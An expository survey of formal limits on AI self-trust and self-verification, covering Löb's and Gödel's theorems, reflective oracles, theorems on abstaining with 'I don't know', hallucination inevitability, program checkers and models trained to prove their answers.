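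Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, also study whether an agent trusts its successor. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify it. Their most realistic theorem covers an agent that knows which rule it will use to choose later, but not what it will choose. Under several assumptions, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption is that a modification changes its response to a single observation. Another is that it values its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the best choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. An agent that overestimates its later choices also meets this second assumption, so its trust in itself is not evidence of competence. They leave open how to prove such a theorem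 for agents with limited computing power.

Randomness can also avoid the paradoxes of self-reference. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query the oracle. Given a program and a probability $p$, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$ and no if the probability is below $p$. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is permitted.

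Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to construct idealised agents that predict their own actions and each other's without an endless regress. Kusum (2026) proves in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that a predictor with access to such an oracle has a form of calibration on every sequence of bits, including sequences that no program could generate. The predictor also learns rules that cover only part of the data, such as every second bit repeating the one before it. But no program can replace the oracle. At best, a program can compute successive approximations that eventually approach the oracle's answers, and there is no general way to tell how close they are.

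### Does Gödel's theorem put human minds above machines?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows the human mind is not a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). For any consistent system of the kind described above, the theorem gives a true sentence $G$ that the system cannot prove. This $G$ is equivalent to "this system has no proof of $G$". According to Lucas and Penrose, a human mathematician can see that $G$ is true, so her mind is not a machine that reasons in that system. Since the argument works for any such system, they conclude that her mind is not a machine.

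But she must know that the system is consistent to see that $G$ is true. An inconsistent system proves everything, including $G$, which makes $G$ false. She learns from Gödel's construction only that if the system is consistent, then $G$ is true, which the system can also prove.

1. If $G$ is provable, the system can prove that it is provable, by the first fact in Löb's proof.
2. Since $G$ is equivalent to "$G$ is not provable", the system can also prove that $G$ is not provable.
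3. It can then prove a contradiction, so it is inconsistent.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, using the third fact instead of the first. It therefore proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence. The mathematician and the machine can both prove this conditional, but each needs a further reason to conclude that the system is consistent.

*Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* cites rebuttals by Martin Davis, David Chalmers and Solomon Feferman, and locates the flaw in the assumption that people can be certain their own reasoning is consistent. The history of logic gives that assumption little support. The second volume of Gottlob Frege's system was in press in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from its axioms. A defender of Lucas could reply that mathematicians do know Peano arithmetic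 to be consistent, but standard set theory also proves this, so a machine that uses set theory can match them. To show that minds surpass all machines, the argument would have to work against a system that captures everything the mathematician can prove, and her confidence that such a system is consistent would rest on confidence in her own reasoning.

### Can a system state its own limits?

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a draft that appeared in September, Buono (2026) goes further than Gödel by claiming that a finite system can never produce a theorem about its own limits unaided, though it can understand one that someone else supplies. Buono applies the claim to language models, security software, legal systems and science.

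The central argument is about systems that rewrite expressions using a finite list of rules. Some expressions match no rule, so the system can't rewrite them. Buono argues that the system can't derive this fact, because each rule acts on expressions and none inspects the whole list. In one example, the rules for addition apply to $0 + x$ and to $s(x) + y$, where $s(x)$ is the number after $x$. Neither rule applies to $a + b$ if the rules don't mention the symbols $a$ and $b$.

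A system with enough arithmetic can derive such facts. It can encode its own rules as numbers, as Buono does later in the same proof, and then check that neither of the two patterns matches $a + b$. The small system in the example can't do this because it lacks the vocabulary to express statements about rules, which is not a general barrier to self-knowledge. For consistent systems with enough arithmetic, no program can decide whether a given statement is derivable. Buono asserts that a program can, since it can list all derivations, but the search may never end if the statement is not derivable.

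Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, which is a direct counterexample to the broad claim. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, but some weaker theories with finitely many axioms prove the same about themselves. A program that lists the theorems of such a theory will reach this one without outside help.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that meets the theorem's conditions cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore cannot prove that there is any statement it cannot prove. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so such a proof would also prove that the system is consistent. The system can still prove that if it is consistent, there are statements it cannot prove.

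A language model can still write that there are truths it cannot prove, because it can produce the sentence without deriving it from axioms. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out more generally that a language model is not a formal theory, so the incompleteness theorems apply to it only insofar as it works as a theorem prover.

### Proof of soundness and evidence of competence

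Most mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, although it can't prove this itself. They have used it for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and Gerhard Gentzen proved its consistency in 1936 using a principle that Peano arithmetic lacks. Logical inductors reach a similar confidence from experience. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, an inductor that works in it becomes ever more certain that no proof of a contradiction exists up to some length, even if that length grows each day as fast as any program can make it. The probability it assigns to there being no such proof of any length stays below 1.

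The forum essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that agents treat their own soundness in the same way, as a belief they are less than certain of and revise when their conclusions turn out to be false. A commenter objects that this doesn't solve the original problem. An agent that reasons in a logic and also believes that the logic is sound can trust agents that use only the logic, but it can't trust agents that share its additional belief, including itself. The objection holds for an agent that acts only on proof. It is weaker for an agent that accepts a small risk of error, because that agent doesn't need a proof of soundness to act.

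Soundness is also the wrong test of whether a system can do a job. The system that got 800 of 1,000 questions right is not sound, but its users know its error rate and can decide whether to accept it. A sound theorem prover may find proofs for only one question in a hundred, which makes it incompetent by almost any standard. Valid reasoning can also start from a wrong description of the task. The forum essay mentions a chess program that doesn't know about castling and so reaches false conclusions about what its opponent can do. A few games against someone who castles would reveal the missing rule, but a proof that the program's logic is consistent would not.

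## Saying "I don't know" when no procedure can settle every question

A system that is never wrong may still leave most questions unanswered. If a system has to reply Yes or No to every question about whether a program halts, some replies must be wrong, because no program solves the halting problem. If it may also reply "I don't know", it can avoid every error by always giving that reply. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses classical results to show which sets of questions cannot be answered in full by a system that never errs but may reply "I don't know".

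### The price of never being wrong

Imamura describes a system by its outputs alone, so the result applies to neural networks and theorem provers alike. The system is a function $F$ that always finishes and outputs Yes, No or Abstain. It is sound if it never gives a wrong Yes or No. It covers a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to every question in the set.

Let $A$ and $B$ be sets of questions with none in common. Suppose $F$ answers Yes to every question in $A$ and No to every question in $B$, and let $S$ be the set of all questions to which $F$ answers Yes. Then $S$ contains all of $A$ and nothing from $B$, so it separates the two sets. A program can determine whether a question is in $S$ by running $F$ and checking the output. So if a system answers every question in both sets correctly, some program can separate them.

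For some pairs of sets, no program can always finish and answer correctly on every member of both. Imamura's example, applied to Peano arithmetic, is the set of sentences it proves and the set of sentences it refutes, meaning those whose negations it proves. For any program $F$ that always finishes, Gödel's method gives a sentence $G$ that Peano arithmetic proves equivalent to "$F$ answers No to $G$". Because $F$ finishes, Peano arithmetic can reproduce its calculation on $G$ step by step and prove what the output is.

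- If $F$ answers No, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, and so proves $G$. The right answer was Yes.
- If $F$ answers Yes, Peano arithmetic proves that $F$ does not answer No, and so refutes $G$. The right answer was No.
- If $F$ abstains, Peano arithmetic refutes $G$ for the same reason. The right answer was No, and $F$ didn't give it.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a sound $F$ must therefore abstain on $G$. A record of $F$'s calculation, with a few lines added, refutes $G$, so anyone who sees $F$ abstain can work out that $G$ is false. But $F$ can't answer No, because that would make $G$ true.

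A programmer could store the right answer to $G$ in a table, but there would be a new sentence that the extended system couldn't answer. If a sound system that always finishes missed only finitely many of the sentences that Peano arithmetic settles, a finite table could supply the missing answers. The extended system would then answer every such sentence, which the proof rules out. So every sound system that always finishes leaves infinitely many of these sentences unanswered.

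A procedure that may run forever can answer every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves or refutes. It lists the proofs of Peano arithmetic, answers Yes when it finds a proof of the sentence, and answers No when it finds a refutation. If Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes the sentence, the procedure searches forever, and a user who is still waiting can't tell whether an answer will ever come. An explicit "I don't know" would end the wait, but no system can give it for every such sentence without also abstaining on some sentences that have an answer. Imamura also shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even a procedure that may run forever is not enough.

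Some parts of mathematics don't have this problem. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1930 that a program can decide every sentence about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, and Alfred Tarski found a similar method for the elementary algebra of real numbers. In these areas a system could answer every question correctly. Imamura adds that we can't infer from this whether a particular language model will do so.

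### Why a cautious system has to give up

A system that always finishes must sometimes stop searching and say "I don't know". *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some simple-looking problems, no program can calculate from the question when to stop.

In one example, a patient called Jen needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time. She can divide it between two treatments, which deliver $a_1$ and $a_2$ per second. If $a_1 = 1/10$ and $a_2 = 1/2$, she should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If $a_1$ is larger than $a_2$, she should have only the first. If the rates are equal, every way of dividing the dose takes the same time, so every division is correct.

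The problem is hard because the question may state each rate as a program instead of a fraction. Given a whole number $n$, the program outputs a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of the rate. Turing defined computable numbers in this way in 1936. Many programs describe the same number, and a system that reasons consistently must answer correctly whichever one it receives. The theorem does not imply that it is hard to compare two rates written as ordinary fractions.

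The first part of the paradox is that if each problem comes in only one wording, there is an AI that answers all of them correctly. The collections of problems in the proof contain only one tie, so the AI can store the tie's one wording and an answer to it. For every other problem, it computes the rates more and more precisely until one is clearly larger.

An AI that must answer every wording, however, is wrong on infinitely many of them. The proof uses the AI's own code to build a failure question. Both rates in the question start at 1/2, and a program describes them. Given the number $n$, the program first runs the AI on this same question for up to $n$ seconds.

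- If the AI hasn't answered by then, the program outputs 1/2 for both rates.
- If the AI answered after $t$ seconds and recommended only the second treatment, the program lowers the second rate to $1/2 - 4^{-t}$. The right answer is then to use only the first.
- If the AI gave any other answer after $t$ seconds, the program lowers the first rate by the same amount. The right answer is then to use only the second.

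The AI is wrong in either case. The program still meets its accuracy guarantee, because for $n$ below $t$ it outputs 1/2, which differs from the final rate by less than $2^{-n}$. To see the lowered rate, the AI would have to run the program for at least $t$ seconds, and by then it has already answered.

If the AI is written in MATLAB, the failure question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code. For $N$ failure questions, the bound grows only by the logarithm of $N$, so one can write a trillion of them with about 12 more characters each. But these questions hardly differ, since each adds a different number of treatments that deliver no dose.

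The errors in this construction are also tiny by any medical standard. If the AI takes ten seconds to answer, its wrong advice lengthens Jen's treatment by about four millionths of a second. The advice still counts as wrong because error in the theorem is the distance between the recommended durations and the best ones, not the time the patient loses.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that any second program that checks the AI's answers and always finishes will misjudge infinitely many of them, even if it is given a correct solution. Suppose the AI recommends only the second treatment, and the checker is given the correct solution of using only the first. The AI is right if the two rates are equal and wrong if the first treatment's rate is slightly higher. Using only the first is correct in both cases, so the solution doesn't show which one holds.

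Random choices don't help the checker succeed on every input. Suppose a randomised checker gives the right verdict with a probability above one half on every input in some set. A program could go through the checker's possible random draws and add up the probability of each verdict until one total passes one half. The wrong verdict's total can never pass one half, so this program is always right on that set without using randomness. No checker without randomness is right on every input, so every randomised checker has at least one input on which it is right with a probability of at most one half.

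The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues allows a checker that is right 99% of the time on nearly all the inputs anyone will ever give it and no better than chance on a few. It therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that an AI is either completely certain of its correctness or no more certain than a coin flip. Replacing a randomised checker with a completely certain one may also be impossible in practice, because a checker that flips 1,000 coins has $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes.

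The fourth part of the paradox is that an AI can give a right answer that nobody can prove right from the standard axioms of set theory. For example, suppose a program outputs 1/2 for both rates unless it finds a contradiction in set theory, in which case it lowers the first rate. If set theory is consistent, the rates are equal and it is right to use only the first treatment. But a proof that this is right would also prove that set theory is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set theory can't prove its own consistency.

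The last part describes an AI that is never wrong. It receives a question and a time limit $M$, and computes the rates more and more precisely. If it finds that one is larger, it answers and includes a proof. If time runs out, it outputs "I don't know". It can answer any question that has a single right answer if $M$ is large enough. When the rates are equal, any answer would be right, but the AI always outputs "I don't know" because it can't rule out a difference too small to have detected yet.

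Bastounis and colleagues define the AI's "I don't know" function, which is 1 for questions that the AI answers if it has enough time and 0 for those on which it gives up under every time limit. The AI can confirm a 1 by answering, but it can never confirm a 0, because more time might produce an answer. For this AI, no program computes the function. Such a program could determine whether two rates are equal and so solve the halting problem. To test whether some program $p$ ever halts, let both rates be 1/2 and lower one by $4^{-t}$ if $p$ halts after $t$ steps. The rates are equal exactly when $p$ runs forever.

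For the same reason, no program can calculate from the question how large $M$ has to be. Whatever limit someone chooses, the AI will give up on some questions it could have answered with more time. When this AI replies "I don't know", it therefore means that its time ran out, not that it has judged itself unable to answer.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove when an AI of this kind can exist for other sorts of questions. There must be a procedure that eventually confirms that a question is in the chosen set of questions the AI should eventually answer, and that never confirms this for a question outside the set. There must also be a procedure that correctly answers every question in the set.

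### A question that only an outsider can answer

In both proofs so far, the hard question depends on the system's own output. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses such a question to compare the system with the people who rely on it. The paper defines three properties.

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but any answer that it gives with a probability above zero has to be correct.
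- A group of people trusts a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. Their reasons may be proofs, tests or both, and they may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at human level if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has at least some chance of giving the solution.

They prove that no system is accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest version of the proof, the system $A$ always finishes and doesn't use randomness. It must determine whether programs are well-behaved, meaning that they halt on every input. Consider a program that runs $A$ on the program's own text. If $A$ outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever. Otherwise it halts.

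1. If $A$ outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever and the output is false. An accurate $A$ therefore doesn't give this output.
2. Since $A$ gives some other output, the program halts, so it is well-behaved.
3. The output "not well-behaved" would also be false, so $A$ must output "don't know".
4. Anyone who assumes that $A$ is accurate can follow these steps and prove that the program is well-behaved.

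For systems that use randomness or may run forever, Panigrahy and Sharan use a program $Q$ that takes another program $P$ and a record of a run of $A$. $Q$ checks whether the record is a genuine run of $A$ on $P$ that ended with "well-behaved". If it is, $Q$ runs $P$ on the same two inputs. Otherwise, $Q$ halts. If $A$ is accurate, any $P$ that passes the check halts, so $Q$ always halts. But if $A$ ever output "well-behaved" for $Q$, then $Q$, given its own text and the record of that run, would run itself on the same inputs forever, and $A$'s output would be false.

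The argument extends to any property of program behaviour that Rice's theorem covers, including whether a program does harm. Suppose a program runs a code reviewer on its own text, does harm if the output is "harmless", and otherwise does something harmless. An accurate reviewer can't approve this program, even though the program is harmless if the reviewer doesn't approve it. The reviewer's abstention is a failure by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition, but a user would want the reviewer to abstain, because approval would cause the harm.

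#### With a time limit

Real machines can't run forever, so Panigrahy and Sharan also consider whether a program halts within $T$ steps. Unlike the general halting problem, this question can always be answered by running the program for $T$ steps. They construct a program that runs $A$ on the question of whether the program itself halts within $T$ steps. If $A$ outputs that it does not, the program halts at once. Otherwise it loops forever.

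If $A$ is accurate, the program does not halt within $T$ steps, because it halts only after $A$ has correctly output that it won't halt in that time. But $A$ has to abstain if it finishes in fewer than $T - c$ steps, where $c$ is the small fixed number of steps that the program adds to $A$'s own. If $A$ output "does not halt" that early, the program would halt before the limit and make the output false. $A$ therefore needs almost a trillion steps to answer a question about a trillion steps, even though a person who trusts $A$ to be accurate can prove the answer in a few lines. The same holds for some questions about whether a path connects two points in a network, since the points can represent stages of a program's run.

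#### With probabilities

One could require only that the system give an answer about as often as that answer is true, rather than require perfect accuracy. Panigrahy and Sharan call a system calibrated if, whenever it outputs "halts" for a program with a probability $p$ above zero, the program's own probability of halting is within 0.25 of $p$, and the same holds for "does not halt". Because this must be true of each program separately, it is a much stronger requirement than ordinary calibration, which lets errors on one question balance errors on another.

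For any calibrated system that always finishes, one can construct a program that repeatedly runs the system on the program's own text and uses a statistical test to determine whether $p$ is above or below one half. The program loops forever if the test finds that $p$ is above one half, and halts if it finds that $p$ is below. When $p$ is not exactly one half, the test is right at least 99% of the time.

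- If $p$ is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1% of the time, which is much too rarely to match $p$.
- If $p$ is exactly 0.5, the test usually never ends. The program halts at most 10% of the time, when it should halt at least 25% of the time.
- If $p$ is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts at least 99% of the time, when it should halt less than 75% of the time.

So $p$ must be 0, which means the system never outputs "halts", although the program halts with a probability of at least 0.99. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always abstains, but their definition would also let it give the wrong answer, "does not halt", up to about a quarter of the time, because that is within 0.25 of the true probability of not halting.

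#### Where the human advantage comes from

The human in these proofs uses the premise that the system $A$ is accurate, which $A$ itself doesn't use. A second machine with the same premise could write the same proof. But if $A$ adopted the premise about itself and acted on the conclusion, it would output "well-behaved", the program would loop, and $A$ would no longer be accurate. Löb's theorem places a similar limit on systems that try to prove their own soundness.

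People are in the same position when a question depends on their own verdict. Suppose that a program halts unless Alice declares that it halts. If Alice never makes a false declaration, she can't declare that it halts, but her colleague Bob can, because the program doesn't depend on what he declares. The same argument applies whether Alice is a human or a machine.

Panigrahy and Sharan claim only that for every accurate and trusted system there are problems that people can solve and the system can't. They don't claim that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they separate their result from the arguments of Lucas and Penrose. Their claim is correct under their definitions, but "human-level" then includes a test that no accurate human could pass if the question were about her own verdicts.

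The premise that $A$ can be trusted also isn't always needed. In the simplest version, anyone can run the program, wait until $A$ outputs "don't know", and see the program halt, so trusting $A$ only saves the time of running it. Trust matters more in the version that covers randomised systems, because the program has to halt on every possible input and nobody can try them all. If the trust is mistaken in that version, the proof has a false premise and its conclusion may be false.

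This result is fairly encouraging for a system that defers. When $A$ abstains on the question about itself, a person or a second machine can answer it. The designers could also build the answer into a new version of $A$, although, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, someone could then write the corresponding program for the new version. A group of machines that jointly produce one verdict also counts as one system, so there is a question the group can't answer either.

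### How often would such questions come up?

All these theorems concern the worst case. They show that a system fails on at least some questions, but not how often. Imamura says so directly. So do Panigrahy and Sharan, who accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They argue, however, that Gödel's and Turing's theorems were also about the worst case and still identified what is impossible, and that a technology people spend so much on deserves the same study.

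Other work has drawn much stronger conclusions from diagonal arguments. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) defined hallucination as any disagreement between a model's output and the correct one, and proved that language models cannot avoid it entirely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that models free of hallucination are mathematically impossible, and that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" because it happens on infinitely many inputs.

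A system can make errors on infinitely many possible questions and still make them rarely. Suppose that only one in a million of the questions a system receives is longer than 10,000 characters, and that it gets all such long questions wrong and all others right. It is wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but on only one in a million of those it receives. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that there is a standard of right answers by which every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. They also prove that, with a suitable training method and enough good data, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes.

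Suzuki and colleagues conclude that practical problems with hallucination should be blamed on the data or the algorithm, not on the limits shown by diagonal arguments. But their positive theorem doesn't show that a low error rate is achievable in practice. It assumes nothing about how the right answers to different questions are related, so a model may need to have been trained on nearly every likely question, which could take an impossible amount of data. The theorem also requires some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, and it doesn't cover cases where the training data differ from the questions the model is asked in use.

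A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone chooses questions to make the system fail. Bastounis and colleagues explain how anyone with the system's code can write a question it will fail to answer correctly. A system that always answers will get that question wrong. One that can abstain fares much better, because the worst failure these theorems make unavoidable is an unnecessary "I don't know".

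Another objection is that real machines are finite, so theorems about unlimited time and memory don't apply to them. The version with a time limit partly addresses this objection, because it concerns a finite number of steps. Bastounis and colleagues reply instead that any world with room to store the AI has room for a failure question, which is only slightly longer than the AI's code. They add that a human using a screen with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string like 00…01 however long it was, so a human-level AI can't refuse long inputs.

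This reply works less well for current language models. A model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, while the longest prompts it accepts contain a few megabytes of text, so a question could never include all its code. Bastounis and colleagues say that the question needs only the code for basic arithmetic, a tiny part of the whole. But a language model uses the same weights for arithmetic as for everything else, so it isn't clear what that part would be. The question could instead contain a short program that calls the model over a network. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, "somewhat more speculatively", that such calls may not be implausible once systems are general-purpose.

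Bastounis and colleagues also present mistakes by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of the paradox in practice. In their tests, the chatbots solved one problem like Jen's and failed on another. The companies keep the chatbots' code secret, so the test questions can't be the ones that the proof constructs. The mistakes show that the chatbots were unreliable at such problems, but ordinary weaknesses could explain the mistakes equally well.

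In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge addresses an argument from Rice's theorem that nobody could ever ensure that a superintelligent AI is safe. CSER replies that engineers only have to check particular programs, and can write them in a form that is easier to check. A code reviewer could accept only programs in such a form and abstain on all others, though this would mean turning away some harmless ones. CSER adds that a program can be predictable in principle and still be too complex to predict in practice.

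Bastounis and colleagues call an AI trustworthy only if it is never wrong, and a system with a selective risk of 6.5% is far from that. Whether a language model needs the kind of "I don't know" function they define depends on the standard its users set. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes this function from ordinary abstention based on a confidence threshold. The paper doesn't claim that current language models reason consistently in the theorem's sense, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but it still cites the theorem in support of tests that reward models for abstaining. Such tests are justified even without the theorem, because a model that guesses when it is unsure makes avoidable errors even on questions that a simple program could answer.

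## Answers that can be checked

A system can be sure of one answer without knowing how reliable it is in general, if it can check that answer. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8,051, whether the system found them by skill or by luck.

### Checking a product of matrices

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices (tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns) by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications, or a billion if $n$ is 1,000. Suppose a program outputs $C$ as the product of $A$ and $B$. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a way to check $C$ that is much faster than repeating the calculation.

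1. Make a column of $n$ numbers, $r$, by flipping a coin for each entry to set it to 0 or 1.
2. Multiply both sides of $AB = C$ by $r$. That means calculating $Br$, then $A(Br)$, and separately $Cr$.
3. Reject $C$ if the two results differ.

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only $n^2$ multiplications, so the test needs about three million instead of a billion.

If $C$ is right, the results always agree. If $C$ is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has an entry that isn't zero, say in row $i$ and column $j$. The test misses the error only if every row of $Dr$ is zero, including row $i$. Now fix all the coin flips except the one for the $j$-th entry of $r$. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes row $i$ of $Dr$ by $D_{ij}$, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two values can make the row zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most one half. For example,

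$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a program outputs 51 in place of 50, the columns $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ reveal the mistake, while $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ miss it.

Ten trials with fresh coin flips miss an error with probability at most 1 in 1,024. This bound holds for every wrong product, even one an adversary chose, provided the adversary can't predict the flips.

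The chance that a product is right after passing ten trials depends partly on how often the program that produced it is right, so it isn't always 99.9%. If a program is right only once in a million times, then among a million of its outputs one right product passes, and so may nearly a thousand wrong ones. With forty trials, the expected number of wrong ones that pass falls below one millionth, so the program's general reliability hardly matters.

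### Using a program to check its own answer

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studies checkers for many other problems. A program checker tests a program's answer to one question, and may run the same untrusted program on other questions as part of the test. It then outputs an answer or abstains. For yes-or-no questions, *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) gives two conditions.

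- If the program is right on every question, the checker outputs the right answer with a probability of at least 3/4.
- Whatever the program does, the checker outputs a wrong answer with a probability of at most 1/4.

Repeating the check and going by the majority makes both kinds of failure as rare as one likes.

One of Blum and Kannan's examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program outputs "same", the checker can run it on altered copies of the networks to work out which point corresponds to which, and then compare the links directly. If the program outputs "different", the checker picks one of the two networks by coin flip, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to compare the shuffled copy with the first network. A correct program outputs "same" if the coin picked the first network and "different" if it picked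 the second. But if the two networks are the same, the shuffled copy could equally have come from either, so the program gives the expected output only half the time. The chance that a wrong "different" passes twenty rounds of this test is less than one in a million.

A failed check of this kind shows that the program made a mistake somewhere, though not necessarily on the original question. It may have been right about the two networks but wrong about a shuffled copy. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, presents checking as a compromise between the older methods of verifying a whole program, which is hard, and testing it on samples, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

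### Usually right, or never wrong

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, has two definitions of an algorithm that does well on average, both given in *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008). Each assumes a source that produces questions $x$ with certain probabilities. Let $L(x)$ be the right answer, $\bot$ the output "I don't know", and $\delta$ a small failure rate.

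- An error-prone algorithm $A$ satisfies $P(A(x) \neq L(x)) \leq \delta$.
- An errorless algorithm always outputs either $L(x)$ or $\bot$, and $P(A(x) = \bot) \leq \delta$.

If $\delta$ is 1%, the error-prone algorithm can answer everything with a selective risk of up to 1%, while the errorless one has a coverage of at least 99% and a selective risk of zero. A program can always answer these questions given enough time, so undecidability is not an obstacle. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that having fast errorless algorithms for every $\delta$ is equivalent to having an algorithm that is always right, usually fast and occasionally very slow. Stopping the slow runs at a time limit and answering "I don't know" converts the second kind of algorithm into the first.

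It is easy to turn an errorless algorithm into an error-prone one by replacing each "I don't know" with a guess. A system that should defer has to do the reverse and replace its wrong answers with "I don't know". Even if it is right 99% of the time, it has to identify the 1% of answers that are wrong.

An algorithm can more easily avoid wrong answers when both a yes and a no come with a proof it can check. For example, the factorisation 83 × 97 proves that 8,051 has no prime factor below 80, and another number's factorisation could prove that it does have one. An algorithm that usually finds the factorisation can therefore abstain whenever its output fails the check. Hirahara and Santhanam consider the class of problems in which every yes and every no has exactly one short proof of an agreed form. They prove that if every problem in this class has a fast error-prone algorithm for every source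 of inputs that a fast program can simulate, then every such problem also has a fast errorless one.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For example, a school may need to know whether 200 exams fit into ten time slots without a clash for any student. A timetable that works proves a "yes", but no known form of short proof covers every "no". An algorithm that wrongly outputs "no" may therefore leave nothing to check.

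Hirahara and Santhanam prove that, for the hardest problems in NP, one can convert error-prone algorithms into errorless ones exactly when a checker exists that works on average. The proof covers procedures that fix all their queries before seeing any reply, and it allows them some extra stored information for each input length. To see why a checker is enough, suppose it runs the error-prone algorithm on 100 questions, and the algorithm is wrong on one in 10,000 questions of that kind. The chance that at least one of the 100 replies is wrong is then at most 1%. If all the replies are right, the checker very probably gives the right answer, and if some are wrong, its second condition still makes a wrong answer unlikely. Blum and Kannan had already asked whether the hardest problems in NP have checkers, and the question was still open when Hirahara and Santhanam wrote.

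Some evidence suggests that it will be difficult to prove the conversion always works. Hirahara and Nanashima (2022), in *Finding Errorless Pessiland in Error-Prone Heuristica*, construct an imaginary device that any program may query. With its help, fast error-prone algorithms exist for NP but fast errorless ones do not. A proof that the conversion always works must therefore use an argument that fails when programs have access to such a device, and many standard arguments still hold when they do. This doesn't show that the conversion is impossible without the device.

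The gap between the two definitions also matters in cryptography, which depends on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, study a problem about how far data can be compressed. Such functions exist if the problem is hard for error-prone algorithms, but if it is hard only for errorless algorithms, the result is a much weaker statement that most researchers already believe. As recently as October 2026, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, proved one of their results twice, once for each definition.

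### Models that prove their answers

A language model's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore train models to give an answer and then prove to a verifier that it is correct. The verifier is a fixed program that people write and analyse. It must be sound, meaning that on every question it rejects any wrong answer with high probability, even one from a system with the verifier's code and unlimited computing power. The model only has to do well on average, and its "verifiability" is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a question from a given source.

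One test of the idea used greatest common divisors. For 212 and 159, the right answer is 53, and the proof consists of the numbers 1 and −1. The verifier calculates $1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53$ and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. If the model answered 51 instead, no pair of numbers would pass the verifier's check.

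The models were small (6.3 million parameters) and learned only this task, on numbers up to 10,000. A baseline model learned from answers alone, and the others also learned from correct proofs. One of these was then trained on its own attempts, reinforcing those that the verifier accepted. Another also learned from the first few steps of the calculation that leads to each proof.

| Training | Right | Right and proved |
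|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers and proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Answers and proofs, then practice with the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers and proofs, with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A user who accepts only proved answers never gets a wrong one, whichever model she uses, but she gets fewer answers. With the model that proved 60.3% of its answers, she would reject the other 39.7%, even though about 97% of those were right. A missing proof was therefore very weak evidence of a mistake. Training with the intermediate steps prevented most of these rejections of correct answers and took little more than an hour, compared with over a month for the practice run.

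The experiment demonstrates the approach on a problem that any computer can solve directly, and each new task needed its own model. In theory, the approach extends to every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Each of these problems has a fast, sound verifier, although producing the proofs may take far more computing than is practical.

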